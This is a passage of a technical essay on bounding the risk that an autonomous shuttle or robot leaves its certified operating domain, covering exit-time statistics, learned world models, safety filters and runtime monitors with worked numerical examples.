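A per-step budget doesn't account for how far each state in D is from the edge. A shuttle in the middle of its lane will leave it only if many gusts in a row push it outward despite the steering's corrections.

Kramers' law, a formula from physics, describes this kind of escape. A particle sits in a valley, and weak noise shakes it until it climbs over a ridge. As *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) presents the law, the average escape time is proportional to exp(ΔV/D), where ΔV is the height of the ridge and D, in this formula only, is the strength of the noise. *Chaotic Kramers' Law* (2025) explains the exponential by dividing the particle's path into short stretches, each a new attempt to escape. Each attempt has a tiny probability of success, which falls exponentially as the noise gets weaker, and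 the average number of attempts is one divided by that probability.

The exponent in this formula is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise, so doubling the standard deviation cuts the exponent to a quarter. For the shuttle in its lane, the exponent falls from 38 to 9.5 if the noise rises from 5 cm to 10 cm per step, and the average time to drift out of the lane drops from about a billion years to a few hours.

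Because of this sensitivity, reducing the noise a little can greatly lengthen the average exit time, but measuring the noise imprecisely can make the predicted time very wrong. The law also holds only if large disturbances are extremely rare. *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier* (2023) covers noise that occasionally makes big jumps. When such noise is weak, the average exit time does not depend on how steep the valley is. For the shuttle, this would mean that stronger steering doesn't help, because a single gust throws it out of the lane before the steering can react.

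### Guarantees for all time

If disturbances have a known upper limit, a system can stay inside D forever. Showing this requires an invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, as long as the stated assumptions hold. The shuttle's steering removes a tenth of its deviation from the centre of the lane at each step. Suppose no gust ever moves it by more than 10 cm in one step. If the shuttle is at the edge of its lane, 1 m from the centre, the steering brings it back to 90 cm and the worst gust pushes it out to 1 m again. The whole lane is therefore an invariant set.

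The shuttle never leaves its lane if gusts are limited to 10 cm. Now suppose that they can reach 11 cm. If nearly all gusts over a few seconds are close to that maximum and push the same way, the shuttle leaves its lane. Such a run of gusts is extremely unlikely at any given time, but if gusts at different steps are independent, it eventually happens with probability 1.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that this sharp division is general. Under their assumptions, if the safe set contains no invariant set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting point. If it does contain one, a system that starts there is safe forever, and a system that starts elsewhere has a chance of getting there. Their method has two steps:

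1. Compute an invariant set from the equations of motion and the limits on the disturbances. This doesn't require knowing how likely each disturbance is.
2. Use recorded disturbances to show that, from a larger region, the system reaches the invariant set within K steps without leaving the safe set on the way. The probability of this is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ, where ε here is the allowed failure rate per step rather than the in-domain bound.

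After that the system is safe for good. The formula looks like the one for a risk budget, but K counts only the steps to the invariant set, so the bound doesn't get worse as the horizon grows. (The recordings might be unrepresentative, so the result holds with a stated confidence, which was 99.9% in the experiments.)

In the first example, the safe set is a disc, and each step halves the system's distance from the centre before a disturbance acts. The disturbance gets stronger further out. In the inner 10% of the disc's area, even the worst disturbance can't push the system outwards, so this part is an invariant set. With ε = 3%, the method certified 87% of the disc, though with weaker guarantees for points that need more steps to reach the invariant set. For a point a little under halfway from the centre to the edge, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 94%. An earlier finite-horizon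 method gave a bound of 0.97ᴷ for K steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on nine systems, the largest with six variables. In every case it certified a larger region than methods that assume the worst disturbance at each step, even when it had to meet a safety probability of at least 80%. In the six-variable system, the certified region was 19% of the safe set, compared with 6.5% for the invariant set alone.

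The assumptions are strong. The designers must know the equations of motion and the set of possible disturbances exactly, and each disturbance must be an independent draw from one distribution that never changes. For the shuttle, they would have to be sure that no gust can move it more than 10 cm. Even then, "forever" covers only the ways of leaving the domain that the model includes, and the model leaves out snow.

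### When a measured rate applies later

Most operators won't have an invariant set. They will have an exit rate measured over a limited period and will want to apply it to a longer one. This is valid if the hazard is constant, meaning a shuttle that has stayed in D for 5,000 hours is as likely to leave in the next hour as one that has just set off.

This holds exactly in one known situation. If many identical shuttles are running and we consider only those that have not yet left D, the spread of their states eventually settles into a fixed pattern, called the quasi-stationary distribution. *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) describes two properties of a system that starts in this distribution, for a standard model of random motion. The exit time is exponentially distributed, which implies a constant hazard, and it is independent of where the system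 exits.

The independence matters for q because an average q from early exits remains correct later if the mix of exit situations is the same in hour 5,000 as in hour 5. If late exits happen on icy hills more often than early exits do, that average is no longer correct.

The hazard can be different before the pattern forms. A region is called metastable if leaving it usually takes much longer than settling into the pattern. The shuttle's position in its lane settles within seconds, so the hazard it creates is constant for almost the whole trip. Other variables settle more slowly. Suppose the brakes take two hours to heat up on a hilly route, and the shuttle leaves D if they overheat. A developer who tests the shuttle only on one-hour trips will record an exit rate that is too low, no matter how many trips it makes.

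Some variables never settle. Tyres wear down, seals age, and the city changes its road layout, so the hazard rate never becomes constant.

### Drift and recertification

Suppose λ starts at one in 10,000 per hour and rises steadily, by the same amount again every 10,000 hours. A trial of 1,000 hours would not reveal this, because the expected number of exits would be 0.105 instead of 0.1. Over ten years at ten hours a day, a shuttle drives 36,500 hours:

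| Exit rate over ten years | Expected exits | Limit on total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.7 | 3.9% |
| Rises steadily | 10.3 | 10.1% |
| Rises, but yearly maintenance restores it | 4.3 | 4.6% |

The number of extra exits caused by the drift grows with the square of the time. The drift increases the expected number of exits by 18% over one year and almost triples it over ten years.

In the last row, the operator recertifies the shuttle every year. Engineers measure the exit rate again and replace worn parts until the rate returns to its original value. Each certificate then covers 3,650 hours instead of 36,500, and drift builds up for at most a year. If the engineers found a higher rate and changed nothing, the certificate would be more accurate, but passengers would face the same risk as before.

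Some guarantees tolerate limited drift. Cosner and colleagues point out that their bound still holds if the distribution of disturbances changes, as long as the variance of each step and its largest unexpected drop stay within the assumed limits. Engineers recertifying such a system can check those two limits instead of re-estimating the whole distribution. Mestres and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, assume a fixed distribution, so their guarantees need a new justification whenever it changes.

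How often to recertify depends on how fast λ can rise, which the operator also has to estimate. Yearly checks suit tyres and seals, but if the city moves a bus stop in February, a shuttle last checked in January will run with an outdated λ for eleven months. A new certificate also restarts only the period that the claim covers, while risk keeps accumulating over the years. With yearly maintenance, each certificate can truthfully state a risk of about 0.5%, which is all that a passenger who rides for only one year needs to know, but a city that licenses the shuttle for ten years has to add up the yearly risks, for a total of about 5%.

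## What changes when the model of the world is learned?

The exit bounds so far relied on equations that an engineer could write down, such as the rule that the shuttle's steering removes a tenth of its deviation at each step. Nobody has such equations for a tower of wooden blocks that shifts while a robot pulls one out. Developers instead record what happens and train a neural network, called a world model, to predict the next state from the current state and the robot's action.

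A learned model has a certified domain of its own, because its developers can check its predictions only where they have data. Suppose the shuttle's developer recorded driving only on dry roads at up to 40 km/h. At 49 km/h the model still produces a prediction, and nothing in the output shows that the speed is outside the recorded range. The shuttle's certified operating domain, D, can't extend beyond the region where the developer can bound the model's error.

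### Why planners end up where the model is wrong

A planner is a program that compares possible actions and picks those with the best predicted outcome. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, warn that a planner "can and will exploit errors" in a learned model. Picking actions by their predicted outcome is enough to cause this.

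Suppose the shuttle's planner compares 1,000 plans for steering past a parked lorry. Each plan would actually leave a gap of 50 cm, but the model's predictions have independent errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The planner picks the plan with the largest predicted gap, which will be about 82 cm. The model's predictions are right on average, but its prediction for the chosen plan is about 32 cm too high.

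Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 plans involve a sharp late swerve that appears nowhere in the data. All 20 would scrape the lorry, and the model's predictions for them have errors with a standard deviation of 1 m. The planner picks one of these 20 plans about 99 times in 100.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, observed something similar in simulated walking tasks when they optimised a policy against a learned model without safeguards. On three of the four tasks, the policy's actual performance could drop quickly after a few hundred rounds of optimisation, which suggests that it had begun to exploit the model's errors.

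Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such an error. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden rectangle. When given actions that would drive the car into the rectangle, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A planner that uses this model would treat the rectangle as a safe route.

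### A domain where the model can be trusted

Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, address this by working out where a learned model is accurate enough and keeping the system there. Let f(x, u) be the true next state after action u in state x, and let g(x, u) be the network's prediction. At a recorded point, the developer knows the error f − g exactly. To say anything about a new point, the developer needs a limit on how fast the error can change. A Lipschitz constant L is such a limit: between any two points, the error changes by at most L times the distance between them. Therefore

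error at the new point ≤ error at the recorded point + L × distance.

The trusted domain D consists of all state-action pairs within a distance r of some recorded point, after Knuth and colleagues drop the points where the model does unusually badly. Let e be the largest error at any recorded point in D, and let b be the largest distance from any point in D to its nearest recorded point. Everywhere in D, the model's error is then at most

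Δ = e + L × b.

In the paper's one-dimensional example, the learned model is a straight line and D is the interval from −1 to 2. The largest error at a recorded point is 0.116, no point in D is more than 0.363 from the data, and L is 0.192. This gives Δ = 0.116 + 0.192 × 0.363 ≈ 0.186. More data would reduce the second term, but Δ can't fall below 0.116 unless the developer finds a better model. Outside the interval, the error may change at a rate greater than L, so the formula no longer applies.

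The radius r must be larger than Δ, or the planner has no space in which to plan. But a larger r includes points further from the data, which raises Δ. If L is below 1, Δ grows more slowly than r, so a large enough r will exceed Δ. If L is 1 or more, the method reports failure.

### Keeping the system inside

Knuth and colleagues' planner builds a path step by step from randomly sampled actions. It accepts a step only if the state and action lie within r − Δ of a recorded point, which puts them at least Δ from the edge of D. The true next state is within Δ of the predicted one, so it should still be in D.

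These errors could add up over many steps, so the controller corrects the path at every step. It looks for an action that, according to the model, takes the system from its actual state exactly to the next planned state. The system then arrives within Δ of that planned state, however many steps came before. It stays inside a tube of radius Δ around the planned path, and the planner rejects any path whose tube touches an obstacle. The planner also checks in advance that the necessary corrections exist and are within the motors' limits.

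Knuth and colleagues tested this in simulation on a two-dimensional system, a quadrotor, and a seven-joint robot arm. They compared it with an ordinary planner that ignored D and, for most of the comparison, had slightly more data. Both planners made corrections along the way.

| System | Guaranteed limit Δ | Worst deviation, planning inside D | Worst deviation, ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
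| Two-dimensional system | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Robot arm | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

In separate tests with obstacles, the quadrotor never collided in 500 runs and the arm never collided in 20. The corrections matter as much as the domain. When Knuth and colleagues switched them off on the two-dimensional system, paths planned inside D drifted out of it, and their average deviation was 12.8, slightly worse than the ordinary planner's. For the arm, the ordinary planner was about nine times faster, and Knuth and colleagues suspect this was because it exploited bad predictions outside D.

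The method has two restrictions. The system needs at least as many controls as state variables. An arm with a motor in every joint meets this requirement, but a car does not. The true system also has to be deterministic. If the same action in the same state can lead to two different results, the error changes by a nonzero amount over zero distance, and no L is large enough to bound that change.

### How sure is the Lipschitz constant?

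Nobody can compute L exactly, because f is unknown between the recorded points. Knuth and colleagues estimate L from a separate set of random samples. They draw many batches of pairs, calculate how steeply the error changes between the two points in each pair, and keep the steepest value from each batch.

Under extreme value theory, such maxima follow one of three types of distribution when the batches are large, and one type has a finite upper end. If the maxima pass a statistical test for consistency with that type, Knuth and colleagues use its upper end to estimate L. They then add a margin so that the result is high enough with probability ρ.

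They need three constants of this kind, one for the error and two for the learned model itself. With ρ = 97.5%, all three are high enough with probability at least 0.975³, or about 92.7%. If they are, the system stays in D, so the exit bound is

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ 7.3%

for any horizon T. The bound doesn't grow with T because it reflects epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge rather than chance in the world. The estimates are either high enough or not, and driving for another hour doesn't change that. But a fleet of 1,000 robots with the same model would rely on the same three estimates, so if those are too low, all the robots are at risk together.

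In theory, raising ρ to about 99.99997% would reduce the 7.3% to one in a million, and the quadrotor's estimate of L would increase only from 0.216 to about 0.233. This calculation is unreliable because the statistical result behind it is exact only for infinitely large batches, and a few thousand samples can easily miss a small region where the error changes abruptly, such as the edge of a patch of ice.

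### Other ways to bound the error

Chou and colleagues drop the requirement for as many controls as states, so their 2021 method can handle a car. They train a controller that makes nearby paths converge, and they calculate how wide the tube around a path becomes when the model is slightly wrong. Their error limit varies from place to place, unlike Δ, which is the same throughout D. The tube is narrower where the data are dense and accurate, which steers the planner towards those regions. The whole tube still has to fit inside D, with extra room for the controller's corrections, because a strong correction may be unlike any action in the data. They tested the method on systems with up to 22 state variables.

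Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, use a different type of model. A Gaussian process gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and larger further away. Under certain assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for every x in the region at once.

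Jackson and colleagues divide the safe set into small cells and use this limit to bound the probability of moving from each cell to every other. They use these bounds to calculate lower and upper limits on the probability that the system stays in the set for T steps. If the safe set is D, the exit bound is one minus the lower limit.

Unlike Knuth and colleagues' method, this one allows noisy measurements and gives a separate result for each starting cell. For some cells, the lower limit was 0 and the upper limit was 1, so the method gave no information about them. In a nonlinear test system, it could guarantee safety for six steps only when the system started in regions around the centre.

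The factor β depends on a number B, which limits how irregular the true function can be. The engineer has to know B in advance and can't confirm it from the data, because a function that matches every measurement may still have a sharp dip between two of them.

### Known and unknown states

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a version of the two bounds. In the late 1990s, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh designed an algorithm called E³ that divides states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the system has tried every action there often enough to estimate what happens next. The algorithm builds a model of the known states and replaces all the unknown states with a single state that the system can never leave.

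Kearns and Singh showed that either a policy that stays among the known states does almost as well as the best policy overall, or some policy has a substantial chance of soon reaching an unknown state. If there is a good policy among the known states, the system uses it. Otherwise it explores, and since each visit to an unknown state brings that state closer to being known, the exploration eventually ends. The argument separates the model's error on known states from the probability of leaving them, much as the basic inequality separates harm inside D from exits.

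E³ visits unknown states on purpose, which is acceptable in a board game but not in a shuttle carrying passengers. MOReL, a method from Kidambi and colleagues, uses the same division to keep a system away from unknown states. It learns from a fixed set of recordings. A state-action pair counts as known if the developer can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution is within α of the true one. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. In the model, every unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, where the system receives the worst possible reward forever.

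Let V be the true value of a policy, meaning its expected total reward when each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Let V_p be its value in this pessimistic model. Rewards lie between −R and R, and τ is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. The theorem states that

V_p ≤ V + S + M and V_p ≥ V − S − M − X,

where

- S = 2R/(1 − γ) × d, and d is the distance between the true and the learned distribution of starting states;
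- M = 2γR/(1 − γ)² × α, which is the effect of model error on known states;
- X = 2R/(1 − γ) × E[γ^τ], which is the effect of reaching unknown states.

With γ = 0.99, the system effectively looks about 100 steps ahead, and values range from −100R to 100R. If α is 0.001, M is about 20R, or a tenth of that range. If α is 0.01, M is 198R, nearly the whole range, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The bound depends on (1 − γ) squared because the prediction can go wrong at any of about 100 steps, and each error can affect the next 100 or so.

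X depends on when the policy reaches an unknown pair. It is about 90% of the range if this happens at step 10, below 1% if it happens at step 500, and zero if it never happens.

X appears only in the second inequality, where it limits how far the pessimistic model can underestimate a policy that would have done well in unknown states. The model can overestimate a policy by at most S + M, however soon the policy leaves the known region, because everything that follows is already given the worst possible value. This is like setting q = 1 in the basic inequality. Because of this caution, the system may reject good policies. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from recordings can do much better.

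It is hard to decide which state-action pairs count as known, because nobody can measure a model's distance from a distribution they don't know. In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data and call a pair unknown if the networks' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold. This worked well in simulation, where MOReL had the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of task and dataset, and the value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the true value. But the theorem assumes a guaranteed bound α on that distance, which agreement between four networks doesn't provide.

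### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Seo and colleagues apply this idea to robots guided by cameras. Their world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. A safety filter checks each proposed action. If the model predicts the robot could no longer avoid a failure after an action, the filter replaces it with a safer one.

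The UNISafe system treats entering a situation where the model's predictions are too uncertain as a second kind of failure. Its filter plans ahead to avoid both kinds. It measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several networks differ, ignoring randomness that they all predict. The uncertainty score is low if every network predicts that a block will slide between 1 and 3 cm, but high if one predicts 1 cm and another predicts 3 cm. A high score suggests a lack of data.

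In the main simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Avoids known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe without separating chance from lack of knowledge | 54% | 18% | 28% |

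The last version failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe, but mostly because it more often prevented the robot from finishing.

Researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded attempts as training data. When they replayed 50 sequences of actions that had toppled the tower, UNISafe prevented more collapses than a filter that avoids only known failures.

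A failure rate of 20% is half the unfiltered rate but still very high for a safety system. Seo and colleagues state that UNISafe does not formally guarantee the absence of failures. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances occur.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing wherever the model is wrong, but *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that they may not. Cao and Bansal trained a model on 1,500 trips by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moves 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty score stayed low everywhere, including there. All the networks had learned from the same trips, so they predicted the same wrong speed, and the car hit an obstacle.

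Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with what the camera shows a moment later. When recent errors are large, it uses a wider range of possible next states and evaluates the action by the worst of them. In the slippery zone, it steered the car away in time.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, also plan for the worst case, but they derive the range of disturbances from the spread of the model's own predictions. Their example is a robot that slides a fried egg onto a plate without knowing how oily the spatula is. The filter has to consider bad outcomes that could happen, but if it also considers impossible ones, it will block almost every action. In tests on a real robot arm, this approach reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

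### What a sound exit bound would need

With a learned model, the exit bound has two parts:

P(τ ≤ T) ≤ P(the error exceeds its stated limit somewhere that matters) + P(the system leaves D although the limit holds).

An engineer can bound the second part with a barrier certificate that allows for the worst error within the limit. The first part depends on calibration, which is how well the model's stated uncertainty matches its actual errors. The usual calibration methods fall short of what the bound requires in several ways.

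Calibrated uncertainty thresholds often limit false alarms, but an exit bound needs a limit on how often the filter misses a large error. Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold with conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a cut-off that new data from the same source will rarely exceed. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones. An uncertainty score that was always zero would pass this calibration because it would never cause a false alarm. Detection also depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3.

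The limit also has to hold in the states that the planner chooses. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) certify regions for a racing drone from 158 random samples, with a permitted error rate of 10%. They point out that this rate applies to states drawn the same way as the samples, not to the states the drone reaches in flight. In the lorry example, only 2% of the plans had very unreliable predictions, but the planner chose one of them 99% of the time. A limit that holds for all states at once, like those of Knuth and colleagues and of Jackson and colleagues, avoids this problem if its assumptions are true.

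The bound on the model's error also has to hold throughout the trip. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on the fraction of steps at which the error exceeds the range they allow for. With plausible settings, that limit might be 12%, or 120 of 1,000 steps. At ten steps a second, the theorem would permit 12 seconds in a row without protection, possibly while the car is approaching an obstacle.

Finally, the limit has to apply to the real world, not only to the latent state. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a safe state and an unsafe one can map to the same latent state, and the filter then treats them identically.

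The limit on the model's error doesn't have to hold everywhere, as Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues show in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). They calculate a safety function whose value at each state is the margin from failure that the controller can maintain against the worst error within the limit. If the limit is correct at every state where this function equals some particular value of zero or more, the controller can keep the system from ever crossing the boundary those states form, even if the model is badly wrong further inside. A developer could therefore collect data mainly near one such boundary. This is practical for a system with a few state variables, such as the quadrotor that Fisac and colleagues taught to fly up and down, but they acknowledge that their method scales poorly to systems with many.

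## Can the system detect that it has left, and what protects it then?

Whether the shuttle hurts anyone after leaving D depends on whether it detects the exit, how quickly it does so and how well its fallback works. Until now q, the limit on the chance of harm after an exit, has been a single number, one in 100 for the shuttle. A developer who wants to estimate or reduce q has to examine these three factors separately.

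Let m be the probability that the runtime monitor misses an exit, and l the probability that it detects the exit too late for the fallback to work as designed. Let h_m and h_l be the probabilities of harm in those two cases, and let f be the probability of harm when the fallback starts in time. The probability of harm given exit is then

m·h_m + l·h_l + (1 − m − l)·f.

Developers usually have only upper limits for these quantities. They should then replace the last term with f, because overestimating m or l would make that term too small. For the shuttle, the numbers might be:

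| After an exit, the monitor | Probability | Harm in that case | Contribution to q |
|---|---|---|---|
| misses it | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| detects it too late | 4% | 10% | 0.4% |
| detects it in time | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |

The total is just under one in 100. A perfect monitor would reduce it by nine tenths, whereas a perfect fallback would reduce it by only a tenth.

A monitor can also raise false alarms, and the fallback it triggers carries some risk. Suppose the shuttle makes one unnecessary stop per 100 hours, and each stop has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring someone, perhaps because a cyclist runs into the back of it. False alarms then add an injury risk of one in a million per hour, as much as all the real exits combined. This risk belongs in ε, like the risk from planned stops on a motorway. If the developer measured ε with the monitor switched off, the true value is eleven times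 the measured one.

A more sensitive monitor can therefore make the shuttle more dangerous. Suppose a new setting halves the missed exits and doubles the false alarms. Catching more exits prevents about 0.25 injuries per million hours, but the extra stops cause one additional injury in the same time. The extra stops do more harm because the shuttle leaves D only once in 10,000 hours, while the old setting already produced 100 false alarms in that time.

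### Checking the listed conditions

The simplest monitors compare measurements with limits. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes monitors that observe a component's inputs, outputs or internal variables to check that it stays in its normal domain. To monitor an ODD this way, the developer first has to turn words like "heavy rain" into numerical limits.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. The method traces the possible causes of a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to conditions that the car can measure. Rain counts as heavy from 0.77 cm per hour, and the worst of five fog levels begins when visibility drops below 60 m. During operation, the readings enter a Bayesian network, which models how the conditions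 affect each other and the object detector. The network produces a confidence score for the detector and an estimate of that score's uncertainty.

They also let a decision tree adjust the limits to fit simulated drives, and some of the resulting rules are odd. If the tree's fog values are visibilities in metres, as in their list of attributes, then a car driving faster than 57 km/h in very heavy rain is inside the ODD when visibility is at most 2,615 m, but outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would be unlikely to write such a rule, and it probably reflects which drives the simulator produced. Such rules are at least readable, so someone can notice the problem before the car uses them.

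### One confidence figure for a whole proof

If the guarantee comes from a proof, the monitor should check the proof's assumptions. For the underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, Ruchkin and colleagues list six:

- the vehicle is in a state that the proof covers;
- it responds to commands as the model predicts;
- its readings of the pipeline's position are accurate enough;
- its readings of the distance to an obstacle are accurate enough;
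- the detector misses no obstacles;
- the detector reports no obstacles that aren't there.

The first three assumptions always matter. While the detector reports nothing, the vehicle also depends on the detector not having missed an obstacle. Once the detector reports an obstacle, the vehicle depends instead on the obstacle being real and the distance being right. (The paper's printed formula swaps missed and false obstacles, but the explanation next to it is clear.) A monitor that required all six assumptions to hold all the time would raise more false alarms.

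Most of these assumptions can't be checked directly, because the vehicle has only estimates of its distance to objects. Each monitor therefore gives a probability that its assumption holds, and *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* examines ways of combining these probabilities. The simplest is to multiply them, so two assumptions with 90% confidence each give a combined confidence of 81%.

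Multiplying is exact only if the assumptions are independent, but dependence is less harmful here than it was for redundant components. If murky water tends to break both assumptions at once, they hold together more often than the 81% that multiplying gives. In the worst case, they never fail together, and both hold 80% of the time.

Errors in the individual monitors matter more. If each monitor's stated confidence can be wrong by up to 5 percentage points, a theorem in the paper guarantees, under some independence assumptions, that both assumptions hold with probability at least 72% when the combined confidence is 90%. The guaranteed minimum is only 20% when the combined confidence is 50%.

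The paper also introduces a measure of overconfidence, the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the true frequency. If overconfidence about the assumptions is at most e, so is overconfidence about safety, because the proof rules out harm whenever the assumptions hold. The paper ignores underconfidence because "false alarms are safe, but missed alarms are not". This is true only if the fallback carries no risk.

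In tests on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the product of two monitors' outputs predicted safety with an average error of 13 percentage points, compared with 24 and 29 for the separate monitors. For the underwater vehicle, the average error was 11 points, about the same as for the better of its two monitors. In both tests, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 points in its worst confidence range. Squaring the product barely reduced this overstatement for the car. It removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average error. These monitors give useful warnings, but they are much too imprecise to support a q of one in 100.

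### A monitor learned from simulated failures

Engineers often know what the system must achieve but not which conditions would prevent it. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) learn those conditions from simulations. Their example is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system in which a neural network uses camera images to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway centreline, and a controller steers according to that estimate.

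They ran 500 simulations and labelled a moment acceptable if the aircraft met a requirement about its distance from the centreline in at least 8 of 10 later time steps. These ten steps began after a gap of five steps, which gives the fallback time to act. A monitor trained without such a gap might detect every exit but too late for the fallback to work, so the developer should choose the gap according to how long the fallback needs.

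They then trained a decision tree to predict the label from the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position. The tree raised alarms mainly between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when the aircraft's own shadow confused the network. Alarms were much rarer on cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet. Black skid marks covered the centreline there, and the monitor had no information about them. Torfah and colleagues added skid marks as an input, and the new monitor raised an alarm after ten time steps on a marked stretch. The backup controller then steered the aircraft back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the marks ended.

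Torfah and colleagues discovered the missing input by watching the simulated aircraft fail. They could not have discovered a condition that the simulator doesn't contain this way. On a real aircraft, something would also have to detect the skid marks. The backup in the experiment was a simple program that imitated a human pilot. A real pilot might take longer to react, which would increase l.

They deliberately accepted more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed dangers, but they advise against a monitor that never misses anything, because it would raise so many alarms that people would start to ignore them. Learning theory can guarantee that a monitor trained on enough simulations will very probably be right in most cases, provided that real operation resembles the simulations.

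### What conformal detectors guarantee

A different kind of monitor looks for unfamiliar inputs without a list of conditions. Many such detectors use conformal prediction, the method that sets UNISafe's threshold. For the shuttle's camera, it works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a score for how strange an image is, such as how badly a network trained on familiar images reconstructs it.
2. The developer computes this score for n familiar images that were not used in training.
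3. During operation, the detector computes the score of each new image and counts how many of the n images are at least as strange. Call this number k.
4. It raises an alarm if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the n familiar ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a detector on this principle that raised very few false alarms and reacted quickly in simulation.

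The limit α holds on average over the sets of familiar images that the developer might have collected. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that it may not hold for the set actually used. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a procedure for finding a stricter cut-off. With 1,000 images, a developer who wants to be 90% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% has to use a cut-off of about 4.1%.

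A rate of 5% per image is still far too high for a monitor that stops a vehicle. At ten images a second, the shuttle would get 1,800 false alarms an hour, though many would come from consecutive images. To reduce that to one per 100 hours, α would have to be one in 3.6 million, and the developer would need about 3.6 million familiar images. With fewer, (k + 1)/(n + 1) could never be as low as α, so the monitor could never raise an alarm.

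As with UNISafe, the more serious limitation is that the guarantee doesn't cover misses, because the ranking argument uses only the distribution of familiar images. To bound m, a developer would also need to know which unfamiliar images the shuttle will encounter and how they will score. For example, a snow-covered road might get a low score because it resembles a pale concrete one.

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran try to bound the probability that an input which passes the detector is unfamiliar. They acknowledge that learning the distribution of unfamiliar data and sampling from it is infeasible, so they derive the bound by drawing samples from a network's compressed representation of familiar data and counting how many violate the detector's constraints. But sampling familiar data can show only how often familiar inputs pass.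 The samples would look the same even if half of all inputs were unfamiliar and the detector let every one of them through. Their approach also assumes that the data in operation come from the same distribution as the training data, which is no longer true once the system leaves its certified domain.

Developers can bound misses and delays for a change that they can describe in advance. *OT-DETECT* (2026) does this for attacks on control systems. Its detector raises an alarm when a running score crosses a threshold h. After an attack begins, the probability that the detector needs d or more further measurements is at most δ if

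d ≥ (θh + log(1/δ))/c.

Here θ is a positive constant, and c depends on θ and on how strongly the attack disturbs the measurements. With θ = 1, h = 10, c = 0.5 and δ = 1%, d is 30, or three seconds at ten measurements a second. Raising the threshold h to 15 reduces false alarms but increases the delay to four seconds. If the attack is subtler and c is 0.05, the original threshold gives a delay of 29 seconds. Someone who doesn't know what the change will look like doesn't know c, so they can't calculate a limit on the delay.

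### Switching while recovery is still possible

An immediate alarm doesn't help if the backup controller can no longer prevent a collision. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 36 km/h towards a closed barrier, and its backup controller brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 25 m to stop, so at 20 m from the barrier a collision is unavoidable. A monitor that checks only whether the current state is safe would still raise no alarm, because the shuttle hasn't hit anything yet.

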